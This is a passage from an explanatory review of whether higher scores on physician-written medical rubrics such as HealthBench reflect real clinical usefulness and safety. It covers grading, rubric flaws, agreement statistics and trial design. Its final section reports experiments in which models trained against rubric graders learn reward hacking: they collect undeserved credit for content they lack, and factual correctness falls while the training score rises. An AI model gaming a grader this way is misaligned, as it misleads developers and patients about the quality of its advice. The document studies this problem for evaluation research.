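# Do Gains on Physician-Written Rubrics Predict Real Clinical Usefulness and Safety?

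## What a physician-written rubric measures, and what it leaves out

A medical rubric is a checklist of criteria for judging one answer to one health question. Physicians write the criteria and assign positive or negative points to each. A grader marks which criteria the answer meets, and the rubric score is the points earned divided by the maximum available. Since 2025, these scores have become a common way to measure how well large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, handle medical questions. Developers also train models on them. Because a rubric covers only text, finding out whether a model with a higher score serves patients and clinicians better requires evidence about people.

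The best-known rubric set is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. According to Digital Watch's *OpenAI highlights ChatGPT health improvements*, the company uses HealthBench and a later companion, HealthBench Professional, to assess its models' health answers. OpenAI also reports the scores in the documents that accompany a new model. According to the change log in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company revised the model's HealthBench values 19 days after publication because it had misconfigured the evaluation. A HealthBench score therefore depends on how the test is set up as well as on the model.

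### How the instrument works

Each HealthBench item is a conversation that ends with a user message, and the model under test writes the next reply. HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025) quotes OpenAI's description of the task as giving "the best possible response to the user's last message." The benchmark has 5,000 conversations, in 49 languages and 26 specialties according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its latest models outperform doctors in medical benchmark*. For these, 262 physicians who have practiced in 60 countries produced 48,562 criteria.

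The HealthBench conversations involve few real patients. OpenAI produced them through synthetic generation and adversarial testing, in which people try to provoke bad answers, according to Fierce Healthcare's *OpenAI pushes further into healthcare with release of HealthBench*. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026), a Chinese rubric benchmark, describes the conversations as largely model-generated. For most items, then, researchers have no patient whose recovery they could look up and no final diagnosis to check the advice against, so the physicians' judgment is the only standard.

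Nearly all the criteria are example-specific, meaning a physician wrote each one for a single conversation. HealthBench also has 34 consensus criteria, which several physicians agreed on and which apply across many conversations. *RubricsTree* (2026) lists referring emergencies and responding appropriately under uncertainty among the behaviors they cover. Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the documentation for an open-source version of the test, sorts the criteria by skill: 39 percent concern completeness, 33 percent accuracy, 16 percent awareness of context, 8 percent communication and 4 percent following instructions.

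An LLM grader (GPT-4.1 in OpenAI's version) reads the conversation, the answer and a single criterion, and returns "met" or "not met". It repeats this for every criterion, typically about a dozen times per answer. Plesner, Northcutt and colleagues (2026), in *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough*, write out the rule that turns the verdicts into a score:

score = Σ wⱼ·mⱼ ÷ Σ (wⱼ where wⱼ > 0)

Here wⱼ is the point value of criterion j, between −10 and +10 in HealthBench, and mⱼ is 1 if the grader finds the criterion met and 0 otherwise. The numerator sums over all criteria and the denominator over only the positive ones, so a penalty lowers the numerator but doesn't change the denominator. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses a variant that gives credit for each penalty avoided. This raises the scores, so results from the two rules are not comparable.

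Suppose a parent asks two models how much ibuprofen to give a two-year-old who has had a fever for two days, is now drowsy and refuses to drink.

| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tells the parent in the opening sentences to have the child seen today | +10 | met | not met |
| Names signs of dehydration to look for | +5 | not met | met |
| Warns against ibuprofen for a child who is not drinking | +6 | met | met |
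| Uses words a parent will understand | +4 | met | met |
| States a dose of any medicine without asking for the child's weight | −8 | met | not met |

The positive points add up to 25. Answer A earns 10 + 6 + 4 − 8 = 12 points and scores 0.48. Answer B earns 5 + 6 + 4 = 15 points and scores higher, at 0.60, although a parent who follows it may keep a drowsy, dehydrated child at home.

Zheng and colleagues call this kind of scoring compensatory because points gained on one criterion make up for points lost on another, and no criterion is compulsory. They object that an average can reward an answer that is correct only in scattered parts. Their own metric gives no credit to an answer that meets fewer than 10 of its 30 criteria. But it counts all criteria equally, and they concede that it does not capture how much worse some errors are than others. A threshold like this would not help Answer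 A.

A rubric's weights can make the score depend heavily on one piece of advice. *OpenAI's HealthBench in Action* (Ravichandran, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) includes a rubric for a hemophilia patient whose joint bleed will not stop. Telling the user within the first two sentences to call for help earns 10 points, and failing to direct the user to emergency help loses 10, so this advice moves the total by 20 points when the maximum is 25. Ravichandran and colleagues examine an answer from their own clinical assistant, DR. INFO. It recommended fluids (+7), left out the call for help (−10) and gave no specific dose of clotting factor (0 of 8), for a score of −3 out of 25, or −0.12.

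Implementations handle negative scores differently. Inspect Evals lets single answers fall below zero and clips only the final average to the range from 0 to 1. Ravichandran and colleagues clip every answer. If one answer scores −0.12 and another 0.60, the first method gives an average of 0.24 and the second 0.30. Clipping every answer also removes the difference in score between a useless reply and a harmful one.

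HealthBench Professional, from 2026, uses queries from clinicians. In *Are We Grading Properly?*, Dixit and Hosseini (2026) count 525 conversations and 1,135 criteria. That is about two criteria per conversation, against a median of 11 in HealthBench, so a single verdict can decide most of a conversation's score. Scores are also adjusted for length, since the length of an answer can sway an automated grader. In *InclusionMed*, the InclusionMed Collaboration (2026) ran 22 models on the benchmark as part of a wider index. Among the ten models that led the index, the median score was 69.1 out of 100 on patient communication and 48.8 on safety and ethics, where individual models ranged from 21.0 to 62.5. An overall score can hide these differences. The group left the original HealthBench out of its index because the test no longer separated current models well enough. The format is still spreading,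 and in September 2026 OpenAI added a benchmark for mental health conversations, which it developed with more than 80 licensed experts (*Introducing MentalHealthBench*, 2026).

### Can one trust the verdicts?

All of this assumes that the LLM grader marks roughly as a physician would. HealthBench includes more than 60,000 verdicts on which physicians have also ruled, so this can be checked. The usual measure of agreement is macro F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms, gives "met" and "not met" equal weight, and equals 1 for perfect agreement. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) reports 0.709 for GPT-4.1, the highest score among the graders compared, which suggests that the verdicts are informative but quite noisy.

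Another common summary is kappa, which measures how much two raters agree beyond what chance would produce. Suppose two physicians each mark 80 of 100 criteria as met. If each chose those 80 at random, they would still agree on about 68 criteria, because both say "met" so often. If they actually agree on 84, that is 16 more than chance out of a possible 32, so kappa is 0.5. A kappa of 0 means chance-level agreement, and 1 means perfect agreement. Dixit and Hosseini, who mainly study flaws in the criteria themselves, found kappas of 0.74 to 0.88 between different LLM graders on met-or-not verdicts. The graders agreed closely, but different LLMs may make the same mistakes.

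Physicians score poorly on these tests. In OpenAI's figures, listed by Inspect Evals, physicians writing unaided scored 0.13, and physicians who could work from the answers of April 2025 models scored 0.48, against 0.49 for the models alone. In the Chinese benchmark, hospital physicians wrote answers to 285 cases and other physicians graded them; the answers met on average 10.2 of 30 criteria. The Decoder reports OpenAI's caveat that doctors do not normally write chat-style replies to medical questions. Rubrics probably reward long written answers that touch on many points, a skill doctors rarely need in a consultation, so a score nearly four times as high is unlikely to mean that a chatbot is nearly four times as useful as a doctor.

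### The score as a reward

Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and reward. The model writes several answers to the same prompt, four in the experiments of Ye and colleagues and eight in *Health-SCORE* (2026). An LLM grader scores each one against the rubric, and an update then makes the better-scoring answers more likely. In the method that both use, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), the push that an answer receives depends on its "advantage":

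advantage = (score − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Four answers with scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.6 have a mean of 0.4 and a standard deviation of 0.14, so their advantages are −1.4, 0, 0 and +1.4. Scores of 0.02, 0.04, 0.04 and 0.06 would give the same advantages. The calculation uses no information about patients, and training reinforces the best of four poor answers as strongly as the best of four good ones.

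Researchers often use the same set of rubrics to train a model and to test it. *Alternating Reinforcement Learning with Contextual Rubric Rewards* (2026) randomly selects 4,000 HealthBench conversations for training and keeps the other 1,000 for testing. The model has not seen the test conversations, but the same group of physicians wrote the criteria for both sets, so a gain on the test set may partly reflect the model learning those physicians' habits.

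Training a model against a rubric can make the rubric a worse measure of answer quality. Before any optimization, scores and quality go together because a model that knows medicine and reads the question carefully will meet more criteria, and will probably also do well on things that no physician thought to list. Training favors the easiest ways to raise the score. The advice may improve, but the answer may also just get longer until it touches on every likely criterion, or use phrasing that the grader credits although the required content is absent, a fault that *MetaRubric* (2026) calls "vacuous credit". If no criterion protects brevity, the model can give it up without losing points. This pattern, in which a measure tends to stop being a good one when it becomes a target, is known as Goodhart's law. Ye and colleagues saw a mild form of it when a score on difficult conversations rose from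 0.147 to 0.500 while the answers became longer and harder to read.

### From the score to the patient

For a higher rubric score to help the feverish child in the earlier example, the higher-scoring answer has to be better advice. The parent has to take the right message from it, which a frightened person skimming a long reply at night may not do. The parent then has to go to the clinic, and the clinician has to recognize dehydration and treat it. Finally, the treatment has to change the course of the illness. Different kinds of study test these steps.

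| Link | What can break it | Kind of study |
| --- | --- | --- |
| From score to answer quality | Flawed criteria, a lenient grader, virtues that no criterion covers | Audits of rubrics; rubric-free judgment, where a judge compares whole answers without seeing the rubric |
| From the answer to what the reader takes from it | Length, jargon, misplaced trust or distrust, a badly described problem | Controlled studies in which people work through cases with or without a model |
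| From understanding to what is then done | Cost, distance, missing drugs, habit, lack of time | Error audits, in which physicians review visit records and mark clinical errors |
| From action to what happens to the patient | Illness that clears up anyway, treatment that fails or harms | Randomized trials that follow patients |

When the reader is a clinician, the same links can fail in different ways. The clinician may already know what the model suggests, or may dismiss an alert when busy.

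A rubric score can be weakly correlated with patient outcomes even if each link between them is strong. Suppose each of the four links has a correlation of 0.7, which most medical researchers would be pleased to see. If the relations are linear and the score is related to patient outcomes only through these links, the correlations multiply, giving an overall correlation of 0.24. Without those assumptions, it could be even lower. Even with just two links of 0.7 each, the first and last variables may not be correlated at all. Evidence on single links therefore cannot replace a study that compares rubric scores directly with patient outcomes.

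Health researchers distinguish process measures, which record what was done in care, such as whether the diagnosis in the notes was appropriate, from outcome measures, which record what happened to the patient, such as recovery, hospital admission or death. Ravichandran and colleagues cite a deployment of AI Consult, a tool that reviews clinicians' notes during visits, at Penda Health in Kenya, with a reported 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors. Both error rates are process measures. They reflect patient care much more directly than a rubric score does, but they don't show whether anyone recovered sooner.

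A surrogate endpoint is a measure used in place of a patient outcome because it is quicker or cheaper to observe, such as blood pressure in place of strokes. Anyone who treats a rubric gain as a clinical gain is using the rubric score as a surrogate, usually without the statistical validation that a drug trial would need. The InclusionMed Collaboration instead writes that clinical uses need a separate assessment of clinical benefit.

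Trials often report their results as an odds ratio. Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 patients do badly under ordinary care, and 800 of 10,000 do badly when clinicians have an AI tool. The odds of doing badly are 1,000 to 9,000 (0.111) under ordinary care and 800 to 9,200 (0.087) with the tool, so the odds ratio is 0.087 divided by 0.111, or 0.78. A ratio of 1 would mean no difference, and a ratio below 1 here favors the tool.

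The confidence interval around that figure gives the range of true effects reasonably compatible with the data. A method that produces 95 percent intervals will capture the true value in about 95 of 100 repetitions. With 10,000 patients in each group, the interval runs from 0.71 to 0.86. With 100 in each group, and 10 patients doing badly in one and 8 in the other, the odds ratio is still 0.78, but the interval runs from 0.30 to 2.07. That result is compatible with both a large benefit and a doubling of the odds of harm, so it does not prove that the tool has no effect.

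Tools for clinicians are also harder to test, because a doctor who learns something from the tool with one patient can use it with the next. Randomizing individual patients would therefore blur the comparison between care with and without the tool, so researchers often randomize clinicians or whole clinics instead, a design known as cluster randomization. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar outcomes, so each additional one adds less information than a patient from elsewhere. The usual correction divides the number of patients by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of patients per clinician and ρ is the share of the variation in outcomes that lies between clinicians. With 100 patients per clinician and a ρ of only 0.02, the divisor is 2.98, so a trial of 10,000 patients provides about as much information as one that randomized 3,400 patients individually.

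## Audits of the rubrics and their graders

Whether rubric scores reflect the quality of answers is easier to test than whether they predict clinical usefulness or safety, because it doesn't require recruiting patients. Researchers can examine the criteria individually, change the grader, or measure the same answers in another way. Their results generally suggest that rubric scores rank models in a roughly stable order but are a poor guide to how good any single model is.

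### Flaws in the criteria

A physician can write a criterion that is clinically correct but still a poor measure. Dixit and Hosseini looked for such criteria in HealthBench Professional and two other medical benchmarks by having LLMs apply RIFT, other researchers' general-purpose list of eight rubric failures. The examples below are invented and use the feverish child from the previous section.

| Failure | What is wrong | Example |
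| --- | --- | --- |
| Subjective | The wording has no objective anchor | "Shows good clinical judgment" |
| Non-atomic | One criterion bundles several requirements | "Names warning signs, gives a dose limit and explains how to take a temperature" |
| Ungrounded | The grader has nothing to check a fact against | "States the correct maximum dose", with no dose given |
| Misaligned or rigid | The criterion has the wrong aim, a false assumption or a needlessly narrow demand | "Refers to ibuprofen by its US brand name" |
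| Missing criteria | The rubric omits something the question calls for | Nothing about other medicines the child has taken |
| Hackable | An answer can collect points without getting better | A point for every symptom listed |
| Low-signal | Good and bad answers score about the same | Only criteria that almost any answer meets |
| Redundant | Several criteria count the same thing | Two separate rewards for "see a doctor today" |

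GPT-5.4, used as a judge, classified 65.4 percent of the criteria in HealthBench Professional as misaligned or rigid and 29.6 percent as non-atomic. Results varied widely across five judges, from 11.4 to 29.6 percent for the share of non-atomic criteria and from 12.4 to 89.7 percent for the share of rubrics with low-signal items. Although these models agree well on whether an answer meets a criterion, they agreed much less on which criteria were flawed, with kappa between pairs of judges averaging only 0.08 to 0.30, depending on the type of flaw.

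Dixit and Hosseini therefore also report what a majority of the five judges flagged. The majority labeled 55.9 percent of criteria misaligned or rigid, 20.6 percent ungrounded, 16.4 percent subjective and 11.3 percent non-atomic, and found that the rubrics for 89.1 percent of conversations lack a criterion that the question implies. The judges barely agree with one another, so their majority vote is fairly weak evidence, and no physician has checked the labels. The figure for missing criteria is the easiest to believe, since a rubric with about two criteria can hardly cover everything a clinician's question calls for.

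### Splitting a bundled criterion

Dixit and Hosseini tested how one of the eight failures, bundling, affects scores. Bundles in HealthBench Professional are easy to find because they are marked with the phrases "at least one of the following" and "all of the following". The test, split-and-regrade, replaces a bundle worth P points with N separate criteria worth P/N points each. The same grader then rescores the same answers, with the rest of the rubric unchanged.

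Suppose one criterion gives 9 points for naming at least one of three warning signs: a stiff neck, a rash that does not fade under pressure, or fast breathing. The other positive criteria add up to 11 points, and an answer earns 5 of them. Of the three signs, it mentions only fast breathing. Under the original rubric, the answer scores (9 + 5) ÷ 20 = 0.70. If the criterion is split into three, one for each sign and each worth 3 points, the answer scores (3 + 5) ÷ 20 = 0.40. If the original criterion had required all three signs, the split would have raised the score from 5 ÷ 20 = 0.25 to 0.40.

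Splitting should therefore lower scores for "at least one" bundles and raise them for "all" bundles. If the grader had only become harsher between the two rounds, both would have fallen. As predicted, on conversations with an "at least one" bundle, answers from Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite lost 8.4 points out of 100 when the model graded itself and 15.9 points when GPT-5.4 graded them. On conversations with an "all" bundle, scores rose by 18.9 points. The effects on the whole benchmark were smaller, a loss of 3.1 to 6.0 points and a gain of 2.7, because most conversations contain no bundle.

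Splitting a bundled penalty, by contrast, can raise a score, because an answer that commits one of three listed errors receives the full penalty under the original rubric but only a third of it after the split. Penalties make up 53 percent of the "at least one" bundles in MentalHealthBench, compared with 11 percent in HealthBench Professional. Splitting all the bundles in MentalHealthBench raised nearly every model's score, by up to 1.8 points.

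None of this changed the order of the models. These are the scores of six models on HealthBench Professional, with Qwen3.8 27B grading all of them:

| Model | Original rubric | All bundles split | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 54.2 | 51.7 | −2.5 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 53.3 | 51.2 | −2.1 |
| GLM-5.2 | 47.5 | 44.6 | −2.9 |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 45.6 | 43.2 | −2.4 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 42.5 | 40.8 | −1.7 |
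| Gemma 4 31B | 41.5 | 39.6 | −1.9 |

The bundles had given every model a similar amount of easy credit, so every model lost 1.7 to 2.9 points. Two models swap ranks only if their losses differ by more than the gap between their original scores. The leader started 0.9 points ahead of the second-place model and lost 0.4 points more, so it stayed ahead by 0.5. When Dixit and Hosseini added a seventh model, on a smaller set of conversations, two models only 0.3 points apart swapped ranks under one of two graders.

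A flaw that affects all models equally doesn't change how they compare, but it does distort claims about how well any one model performs, and it may distort the comparison too if a developer trains on the rubric. Splitting a compound criterion into separate ones isn't necessarily better. If a criterion rewards telling a parent either to call an ambulance or to drive to the emergency department, a good answer picks one, and after a split it would earn only half the points. Dixit and Hosseini leave clinicians to decide which scoring better reflects the quality of an answer.

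### How much depends on the grader

The choice of grader changes scores more than bundling does. The clearest comparison comes from *MeditronFO* (Theimer-Lienhard, El Guedj and colleagues, 2026), a Swiss project that builds medical LLMs from fully public data. The team ran OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b on HealthBench and had two open models grade the answers. OpenAI had already published scores for the same model with GPT-4.1 as the grader.

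| Grader | All conversations | Hard subset | Consensus criteria only |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI's own run) | 53.0 | 22.8 | 90.6 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 59.9 | 34.4 | 84.2 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 69.3 | 50.2 | 90.1 |

The first row comes from a separate set of answers, so differences in the answers could explain part of the gap between its score and the others. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues think they don't, because their run, with the model at its lowest reasoning setting, outscored OpenAI's run at the highest (57.6). The other two scores are for identical answers and still differ by 9.4 points, about as much as the project's training recipe added to its largest model (from 39.4 to 49.3).

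No single correction would make the graders comparable, because Gemma scores 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 on the full set and 11.6 higher on the hard subset, but 6.4 lower on the consensus criteria. Rankings should therefore never mix scores from different graders, and a gain measured with one grader needs confirmation with a second.

The size of a gain also depends on whether scores are adjusted for answer length. OpenAI's published code includes an adjustment that subtracts 1.47 points for every 500 characters beyond 2,000 and adds points for shorter answers. This adjustment cut the gain of the project's largest model from 10.0 points to 4.6 and turned another of the project's models' gain of 0.8 into a loss of 1.4.

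Model graders can also favor their own outputs. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that this bias can significantly skew HealthBench scores, although graders from the Llama family showed little of it. The bias was stronger on negative criteria and comparatively weak on instruction following, where a grader can verify compliance more easily. This is a concern for safety because the negative criteria describe harmful advice.

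### Agreement with physicians, and what it is worth

Gemma, the grader that gave scores 6.9 points higher than GPT-4.1 did, passes the usual validation test. Its macro F1 against HealthBench's physician verdicts is 0.698, compared with 0.672 for physicians measured against each other. It probably passes despite its higher scores because the physicians judged only the 34 consensus criteria, on which Gemma is stricter than GPT-4.1. Gemma is more lenient on the example-specific criteria, which are far more numerous and have no physician verdicts.

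The physicians' verdicts are also an unreliable standard. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found that physicians disagreed on 22.5 percent of 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer judged on one criterion. The physician's identity explains only 2.4 percent of the variation in verdicts, so harsh or lenient individuals are not the main cause. The criterion explains another 15.8 percent. The remaining 81.8 percent is specific to the particular case, and neither the medical specialty nor the wording of the criterion accounted for much of it.

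The odds that physicians disagreed were 2.55 times as high when a conversation lacked information that someone could have supplied as when nothing was uncertain. Genuine medical uncertainty made no difference. Better-written conversations might therefore reduce disagreement, but only slightly, because missing information explains about 3 percent of the variation in it. Physicians disagreed more often than average on emergency referrals (25.8 percent), where a wrong verdict could matter most.

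Even good agreement would not prove that the verdicts are right. *Position* (Kaul and Khurshid, 2026), which argues that medical AI neglects treatment outcomes, examines 5,105 cases in which GPT-4.1 and two clinicians judged whether an answer was free of factual errors. All three agreed in 66.2 percent. If the unanimous verdicts are correct, GPT-4.1's accuracy could range from 66 percent, if it was wrong in every other case, to 100 percent, if it was right in all of them. The clinicians' accuracy would be about 88 percent at the first extreme and 79 percent at the second. Both extremes are implausible, but the data fit either one because nobody checked the answers against anything except opinion.

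Raters have particular trouble agreeing about safety. Theimer-Lienhard and colleagues also tested how well an LLM judged answers to difficult cases without a rubric. On 576 pairs of answers where the clinicians were unanimous about the better one, the LLM's overall choice agreed with theirs at a kappa of 0.58. On which answer was safer, kappa fell to 0.31, and clinicians agreed with one another no better. Part of the drop may be because raters found many pairs equally safe, since kappa tends to be low when one verdict is much more common than the others. Still, clinicians agreed less about safety than about any of the other four qualities they rated.

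### Evidence, country and author

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *GAPS*, object that people write and weight HealthBench's criteria without a transparent rationale or a formal link to the hierarchy of medical evidence, which ranks randomized trials, for example, above observational studies. A reader therefore can't tell whether a "correct" answer matches what the guidelines recommend. In their own benchmark, a software agent derives 1,691 criteria for 92 questions from a lung cancer guideline and the literature it cites. Automated verdicts on these criteria matched the consensus of five senior clinicians 90 percent of the time, with a kappa of 0.77.

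The objection is right that the criteria lack citations but probably overstates the problem. Kaul and Khurshid examined the criteria in HealthBench Professional that concern clinical facts or decisions, and traced about 86 percent of them to a passage in a guideline or similar document. The physicians had mostly followed the guidelines without citing them. Guidelines do not justify the point values, however, because a guideline may recommend a test without specifying whether mentioning it deserves 4 points or 9. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) links each of its medical criteria to a record of the source passage, its version and the region it applies to, so that the benchmark's makers can find the affected criteria when a guideline changes.

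The region matters because correct advice differs between countries. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 HealthBench consultations to Japan. Physicians checked changes such as replacing a foreign ambulance number with 119 or substituting a different form of the blood thinner heparin. The group then graded 18 models on this version and on a plain machine translation. For criteria whose text had changed, 17.7 percent of verdicts flipped between the two versions, compared with 7.3 percent when the grader repeated the same grading.

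The ranking of the models was fairly stable here too. Kendall's tau, which is the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders, was 0.817. With 18 models there are 153 pairs, so about 14 of them switched order. A developer choosing between models could accept that, but a stable ranking doesn't help a patient in Osaka who needs an ambulance if the rubric rewards giving the wrong emergency number.

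Writing criteria by hand is expensive, so it matters whether physicians need to do it. *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation* (Shah, Hines and colleagues, 2026) compared rubrics by clinicians and by OpenAI's o3 model for 823 patient encounters, most of them real. The rubrics scored notes from a program that turns recorded visits into chart entries. Each clinician picked the best and worst of several notes, then wrote a rubric. The rubric counted as valid only if an LLM grader always scored the best note above the worst across three runs. Of 5,797 rubrics, 3,060 passed. Clinicians often failed to turn even a clear preference into criteria the grader could apply.

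For each encounter, Shah and colleagues used each rubric to rank ten notes, and they repeated this for seven versions of the program. In the first four versions, two clinicians' rubrics ranked the notes more similarly (median tau of 0.47 to 0.57) than a clinician's rubric and the model's did (0.34 to 0.44). In the last three, agreement between clinicians' rubrics fell to between 0.38 and 0.43, while agreement between clinicians' rubrics and the model's was between 0.42 and 0.46. A tau of 0.42 means that two rubrics put about 71 percent of pairs of notes in the same order.

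Shah and colleagues attribute the change partly to a ceiling effect. The median score had risen from 84 to about 95 percent, and notes that are all nearly perfect are hard to rank. They also credit improvement in the model-written rubrics, but this is doubtful because the study produced only one such rubric per encounter, and the notes changed between versions. At $0.02 each, against $29.50 for clinician-written ones, model-written rubrics are attractive for routine checks. The result covers only whether one product's notes record a visit faithfully, and the product's maker funded the work. It does not show that a model can decide what good medical advice must contain.

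### Do rubric scores track other measures of quality?

If a rubric score reflects the general quality of health information, it should rise and fall with other signs of quality, such as sound sources. Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Does the Citation Matter?* using AI Overviews, the summaries by Google's Gemini model that appear above search results. In September 2026 they sent Google 3,611 English-language questions from HealthBench and had GPT-4.1 grade the 3,474 usable overviews against the physicians' rubrics. The overviews earned 38.2 percent of the available points. They scored higher on accuracy (54.2 percent) than on completeness (21.6 percent), which is unsurprising given their average length of 283 words.

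Rubric scores for accuracy and completeness were almost unrelated to the quality of the cited sources or to how well those sources supported the overviews. Agnoli and colleagues rated the cited pages on two established checklists for health websites, which cover items such as a qualified author, references and dates. The rank correlations with the rubric score were −0.05 and 0.10, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. They also used a classifier to check whether the cited pages supported each overview's statements. After correcting for the classifier's errors, they estimated that 56.7 percent of the statements it could check had support. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of its cited pages gave that advice. The correlation between support and rubric score was 0.01.

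The classifier agreed with human coders on only 81 of 100 statements, so its errors could hide a weak relation. But overviews without citations scored as well as those with citations (40.4 versus 39.2 percent), and that comparison doesn't involve the classifier. Gemini may write largely from what it learned in training and add sources afterwards. A good rubric score doesn't ensure that the linked sources contain the advice.

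The same audit shows how much depends on the wording of a criterion. HealthBench has a general consensus criterion that an answer contain no factual errors. It applied to 861 overviews, and 93.4 percent of them passed. For 2,065 overviews, the rubric named a specific inaccurate or potentially harmful claim to avoid, such as checking blood levels every two weeks for a drug that could become toxic within days. Of these overviews, 22.2 percent made at least one claim their rubric warned against. Among those that had passed the general criterion, 28 percent did. GPT-4.1 made these judgments, so some will be wrong, but the gap is large enough to matter. A grader seems to catch an error far more reliably when a physician has described it in advance. The rubrics for the other 1,409 overviews contained no such specific warning.

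### Averages and rare dangerous answers

Even when a rubric catches a dangerous statement, the average score can hide it. Suppose an older and a newer model each answer 1,000 questions worth 20 points each, and a dangerous instruction lowers a question's score by 8 points, or 0.40. If the newer model gives dangerous instructions twice as often but earns one more point on every question, perhaps by listing another symptom, its average can still be higher.

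| | Older model | Newer model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answers without a dangerous instruction | 990, scoring 0.50 | 980, scoring 0.55 |
| Answers with one | 10, scoring 0.10 | 20, scoring 0.15 |
| Mean score | 0.496 | 0.542 |
| Mean if dangerous answers score zero | 0.495 | 0.539 |

The mean rises by 4.6 points while the number of dangerous answers doubles. The last row uses Chen and colleagues' rule, which gives zero to any answer with a critical error. This is sensible for judging a single answer, but it hardly changes the mean, because 20 answers in 1,000 carry too little weight. Developers need to report the rate of dangerous answers separately.

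Chen and colleagues report that, among the 2025 models they tested, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro made almost no critical errors. Claude Opus 4's critical error rate rose from 3.3 percent on factual questions to 25 percent on questions where the evidence was incomplete, but the 25 percent is very imprecise because there were only seven such questions.

Small test sets measure rare events poorly. If a model gave no dangerous answers in the 525 conversations of HealthBench Professional, the usual 95 percent bound means its true rate could still be as high as about 1 in 175. Borgohain and Mariathas cite an estimate that more than 40 million people a day ask ChatGPT about health. If each asked one question, even a rate of 1 in 1,000 would mean more than 40,000 dangerous answers a day.

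### Text checked against text

Audits of this kind can measure reliability and expose bias, but they can't show whether patients benefit, because the criteria, guidelines and opinions they rely on may all miss what a particular patient needs.

Kaul and Khurshid give an example from a published case report. An 87-year-old woman took diltiazem for her heart, and it made her legs swell. The furosemide she took for the swelling worsened her low potassium. Her physician stopped the diltiazem, reduced the furosemide and successfully treated both the heart condition and the swelling. When Kaul and Khurshid put the case to OpenEvidence, an AI search tool for clinicians, it explicitly based its answer on guidelines and recommended a higher furosemide dose. That answer might well have scored highly on a rubric with every criterion tied to a guideline.

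One case doesn't show how often this happens. But large studies estimate that physicians follow guidelines in only 55 to 60 percent of their care, while 86 percent of the clinical criteria in HealthBench Professional match guidelines. Outdated knowledge or haste surely explains some of that gap, but some of it may reflect good judgment about individual patients that physicians leave out when they write criteria. Separating these explanations would require data on patient outcomes.

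## Experiments that train models to score higher

Audits mostly test rubrics on models as developers released them. Training is a harder test of a rubric, because the model changes its answers in whatever way earns points. In three experiments from 2026, researchers trained small open models to score higher on medical rubrics and then checked what else had changed. The trained models covered more of the content listed in the criteria, but LLM judges that compared whole answers without seeing the rubric mostly preferred the untrained models. Two other projects report broad gains, although they didn't check in the same way whether the answers had become worse.

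The three experiments took their training material from RubricHub, a public collection of rubrics with criteria written by LLMs. Physician-written criteria were used only for testing, through HealthBench. The results are therefore direct evidence about optimizing a model against medical rubrics in general, but only indirect evidence about training on physician-written ones.

### Credit for content that isn't there

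A rise in the score can mislead either because the grader credits an answer with content it lacks or because the grader applies the rubric correctly but the rubric rewards the wrong things. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* separates these two problems.

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on 12,519 medical questions. One run used GPT-4o-mini, a cheap and fairly weak model, as the grader, and another used the stronger gpt-oss-120b. A panel of three leading models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers on the same criteria but was not used in training. On the untrained model's answers, the weak grader agreed with the panel's majority on 82.9 percent of verdicts and the strong grader on 92.1 percent.

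Every 25 training steps, the team took the criteria that the training grader marked as newly met and calculated what share of them, by weight, all three panel members judged unmet. This share rose from 39 to 65 percent by the end of training with the weak grader, but stayed between 15 and 21 percent with the strong grader.

The model scored lower on HealthBench, as graded by GPT-4.1, when it was trained with the weak grader than with the strong one. With the weak grader, its HealthBench score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 after 200 steps, then slipped to 0.277 by step 450. The training score kept climbing, so a developer who watched only that score would have missed the decline. With the strong grader, the HealthBench score reached 0.319 and ended at 0.316.

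The weak grader gave about seven times as many undeserved credits as the strong one, but both made the same kinds of mistake. Across the medical runs and two parallel runs on science questions, 36 percent of the 53,447 undeserved credits went to answers that met only part of a compound criterion. Another 35 percent went to answers that only implied what the criterion required, and 29 percent went to answers that gave a related idea or the general topic instead of the specific claim. A model in training can also exploit compound criteria, which Dixit and Hosseini found to distort scores even without training.

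The team also found a warning sign that doesn't require the panel. They showed the model the rubric, had it write answers, and measured how much less likely it would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. This gap narrows as the model learns to write such answers without seeing the rubric. In every run, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked, so a developer could use it to decide roughly when to stop training.

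### What the rubric doesn't ask for

A better grader solves only the first problem. For the run with the strong grader, the panel compared the trained and untrained models' answers to 500 test questions, once with the rubric and once without. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained model on 85.8 percent of questions, but without it, the panel preferred the untrained model on 78.4 percent. Among the 432 questions where neither comparison ended in a tie, the two methods gave opposite verdicts on 312, or 72 percent.

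The rubric-free judges also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several qualities. The table shows their average ratings for the RubricHub test questions and for HealthBench questions, which the same trained model also answered.

| Quality | RubricHub, before training | RubricHub, after | HealthBench, before | HealthBench, after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | 4.60 | 5.44 |
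| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | 4.78 | 4.36 |
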